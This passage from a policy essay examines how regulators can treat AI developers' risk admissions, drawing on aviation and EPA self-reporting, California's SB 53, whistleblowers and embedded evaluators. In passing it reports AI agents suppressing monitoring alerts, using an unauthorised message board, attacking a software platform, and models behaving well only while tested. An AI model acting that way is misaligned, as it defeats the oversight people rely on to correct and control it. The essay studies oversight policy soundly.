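| 10% | 6.6 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 | Do nothing (10) |
| About 17% | 8.3 | 11.3 | 14.3 | 17.3 | Do nothing (16.7) |
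| 40% | 14.4 | 18.8 | 23.2 | 27.6 | Restrict (20) |

When the chance of danger is 10%, using the test that is right 80% of the time leads to a total loss of 9.2 on average. Running the test accounts for 2 of this, restrictions after correct alarms for 1.6, missed dangers for 2, and unnecessary restrictions after false alarms for 3.6.

Inspection is still the best choice in every row if the test is right 80% of the time. Below about 77%, it stops being worthwhile in the 10% and 40% rows, so with a test that is right 70% of the time, the regulator should do nothing at 10%, inspect at 17% and restrict at 40%. Inspecting at 17% remains worthwhile until the test's accuracy falls to about 62%, because a regulator close to the 20% dividing line gains the most from the result.

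AI tests may be more likely to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm but sometimes misses a danger. If the chance of danger is 10%, the test can miss up to three-quarters of dangers and still be worth running. If the chance is 40%, the test is worse than immediate restriction once it misses more than about 31% of them. The more credible a warning is, the fewer dangers a test must miss before a regulator can rely on the test to clear the model.

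The results also depend on the assumed size of the harm and how much of the danger the restriction removes. If it removed only half the danger, perhaps because developers abroad carried on, restriction would be worthwhile only if the probability of danger were above 40%, instead of 20%. If the harm were 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 0.2%, and even a listener who gave the warning no weight would restrict. This follows Price's principle about very large dangers. But the decision would then depend almost entirely on the listener's starting estimate of 10%, which Big Technology would call guesswork.

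Regulators needn't use the same standard of proof for every decision. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's point that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Deciding whether to inspect a company is more like the emergency room's decision, because a mistaken inspection does little harm, while imposing a large fine is closer to a criminal conviction. An admission can therefore justify an inspection even when it is too weak to justify a fine.

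### Why companies might stop admitting risks

A regulator who restricts companies after they admit risks gives them a reason to stop admitting them. In California's suit against OpenAI, for example, Bonta cited the company's own disclosure that agents inside it could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press. Both were useful for the public to know, and the next company with such results now has a reason to withhold them. In June, during the dispute over Fable 5, US officials had already quoted Anthropic's own warnings to argue against the company.

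Suppose a restriction would cost a developer 20, and the regulator has a 25% chance of finding the hazard without help. A developer that reports the hazard loses 20, while one that keeps quiet loses 5 on average. To make reporting cheaper, the regulator would have to fine developers it catches keeping quiet more than 60, on top of the restriction. If it gave developers that report a milder restriction costing only 8, a fine of more than 12 would be enough. If it instead offered no leniency but had a 50% chance of finding the hazard itself, the fine would need to exceed only 20.

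Economists have pointed out that outsiders can infer bad results from a company's silence. If every developer knows how dangerous its model is and can prove it, the one with the safest model will publish its results. Buyers will assume the others are worse, so the next safest will publish too, until only the worst stay silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. The argument fails if outsiders don't know whether the company has run the test.

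Silence about AI risk is too common to prove much. Saeri and colleagues found that 32% of the world's 100 largest companies publicly acknowledged no AI risk, and estimated the figure at 62% for the largest 1,000. Many of those companies only use AI and may have little to admit. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that companies under-reported climate and cybersecurity risks until regulators intervened.

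Requiring AI developers to run particular tests and report the results removes much of the advantage of staying silent. Compulsory reporting can also change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that British companies required to publish their greenhouse gas emissions cut them by about 8% relative to European competitors.

### Self-reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place about six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

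The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names and other identifying details before sharing information from the reports.

Pilots who report an event to NASA get limited immunity from FAA penalties. The FAA may still record that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event within 10 days and the violation was not deliberate. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. The FAA can also act on anything it learns from another source.

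The system has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people will admit mistakes when they are protected and trust whoever receives the report. It is harder to show how many accidents the system has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. NASA also warns that voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs.

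A similar body could be useful for AI near misses. If OpenAI had reported to it when staff first saw an agent using the unauthorised message board, other developers might have found a weakness in their own tests. But anonymity would be harder to protect, because there are thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers. NASA can hide which pilot descended too early, but a report about hundreds of agents attacking a software platform would probably not stay anonymous for long.

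### Self-reporting to the Environmental Protection Agency

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is a closer comparison because it offers leniency to companies. Under its 1995 audit policy, a company that finds its own violation can avoid the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness. The company must normally disclose the violation within 21 days, correct it within 60, and take steps to prevent another. It must also come forward before the EPA or someone else would probably have found the problem. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm, and the EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law.

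OpenAI would have had trouble meeting similar conditions in 2026. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI admitted its part, and OpenAI's report to Australia about the Medicare portal may or may not have met a 21-day deadline.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel have tested how well the audit policy works. In 2008 they found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, or if a law gave them immunity. Leniency therefore seems to work best alongside a real chance of getting caught, as in the numerical example. In 2011 they found that facilities that disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance.

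Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico were less impressed. They compared self-reported violations with those the agency found, and concluded in 2004 that the self-reported ones were typically minor. More of them concerned paperwork and fewer concerned emissions. An AI regulator that relied on voluntary reports could easily end up with a long list of small incidents and nothing about the model that worried the company most.

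### Penalties for false statements

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not misrepresent how well they follow their own published safety procedures. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) limits this to certain kinds of incident, including unsupervised cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model evading its developer's control.

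The ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, so a company that invented a danger to impress investors could in theory break it. But legislators added an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Amodei's forecast about AI agents seizing the internet would very probably fall under the exception, even if it turned out wrong. A false claim that a company had run a safety test, or that a test had found no problems, probably would not be covered.

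The analysis also records that legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face the penalty, so a single violation would cost them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A lie that protected one successful product would be worth far more than the penalty.

The ban might also lead companies to say less. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that a company would be safest not talking about catastrophic risk at all, particularly if it held an unpopular view. The good-faith exception reduces this danger, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a company to say nothing.

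California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). They must also report certain incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk (Mayer Brown, 2025). Officials can therefore compare a company's public statements with its reports to the state, but outsiders can't, because the summaries of internal assessments are confidential, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

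### Sworn testimony

Although lying under oath is a crime, testimony under oath may not reveal what an executive believes, because to convict an executive of lying about a belief, prosecutors must prove that the executive privately believed the opposite. In April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies swore to a congressional subcommittee that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The Justice Department investigated but never charged any of them with perjury.

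The tobacco companies' internal documents were much more useful. In 2006 a federal judge relied heavily on them when she ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades about smoking and nicotine.

The same would probably happen with AI. A senator who asks Altman under oath whether he fears extinction will get an answer that nobody can disprove. The senator would do better to ask when staff first saw an agent reach the internet, which tests the company ran and who read the results, because investigators can check those answers against emails and computer logs. An oath is a fairly good check on an executive's account of events but does little to show whether a forecast is sincere.

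### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a hazard that their company has left out of its public statements. SB 53 protects certain employees who report such a hazard to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or some of their colleagues. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law.

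The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from it before the bill passed, and the list of people an employee may tell does not include outside evaluators.

That last gap may matter. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its sensitive-information policies. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had fired them for how they communicated with third-party evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak" and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed his characterisation and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

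A company has to protect secrets such as its model weights, so the dismissals may have been justified. But even justified dismissals could discourage employees from talking to evaluators, and an evaluator who hears only from managers will miss a lot.

Whistleblowers can be wrong too, and they can't report a problem that no employee has noticed. Their reports are most useful when they lead a regulator to a document or a test, as Markopolos's complaint about Madoff should have done.

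### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator working inside a company can check claims about unreleased models that outsiders otherwise have to take on trust. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test just before release isn't enough. It says such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that a model can do damage while only the company is using it, and that safety depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model.

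Six days after Amodei's pledge of 12 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and others set out basic requirements for evaluators in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They said evaluators should control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company they evaluate, and take no payment that depends on their findings.

Anthropic announced its arrangements with METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can criticise in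 public without revealing the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, so the arrangement seems to break the forum's condition about other business. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they examine.

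OpenAI followed on 16 November with four pilot programmes, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Altman had promised in September to give access like an employee's, but the pilots offer less, as critics including Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*) have said.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data or model architecture, and some redactions |
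| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | It needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, over four months | OpenAI selects the staff it can interview and may withhold some information |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
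| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | OpenAI | Training runs and unwanted behaviour | It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, which is a poor arrangement for an employee who wants to complain about OpenAI. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such programmes exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak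 to other staff.

Apollo's terms include a sensible compromise on publication. According to its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

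Evaluators also need enough time. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

METR's work at Anthropic best shows what an inside evaluator can add. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

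The public wording was accurate, but it left out the company's uncertainty. It also fits the marketing explanation slightly less well, since a company eager to look powerful could have rounded the figure up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. A regulator could use both findings without knowing why Anthropic chose its words.

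Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

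That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a government inspector with a duty of confidentiality. An inspector with legal powers could also stay even if the company wanted them to leave. For now, the companies choose the evaluators, set most of the terms and can end the arrangement.

### Who sets the agenda

Big Technology worries that a debate dominated by predictions of extinction will produce terrible policy. Critics quoted by CNBC object that the AI companies are writing the rules themselves, and compare this to asking the biggest banks to protect everyone from a financial crisis. If a regulator acts on unproven warnings, developers can decide which dangers it works on just by talking about them.

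The objection is strong if a regulator restricts a model because its maker sounded frightened. It is weaker if the regulator only inspects the model, since the inspection may show that the maker was wrong. But inspections take staff time, and a regulator that has enough staff for ten a year shouldn't let companies choose all ten.

Companies' lists of risks also leave out a lot. Saeri and colleagues compared the risks that companies publicly acknowledged with the judgement of 272 experts on AI risk. The experts considered the race to deploy AI at the expense of safety one of the most severe risks, but almost no company acknowledged it. Companies in the roles that experts thought most responsible for dealing with a risk were no more likely than others to mention it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't in the sample, have both talked publicly about the race, but they tend to mention it when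 explaining why they can't slow down alone.

Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies report on a standard set of risks, plus others that fit their industry and role in AI. The regulator would then choose most of the questions, and a company could add to the list but not replace it. An inspector who visits because a developer has warned about rogue agents could also ask about fraud, discrimination and worker safety.
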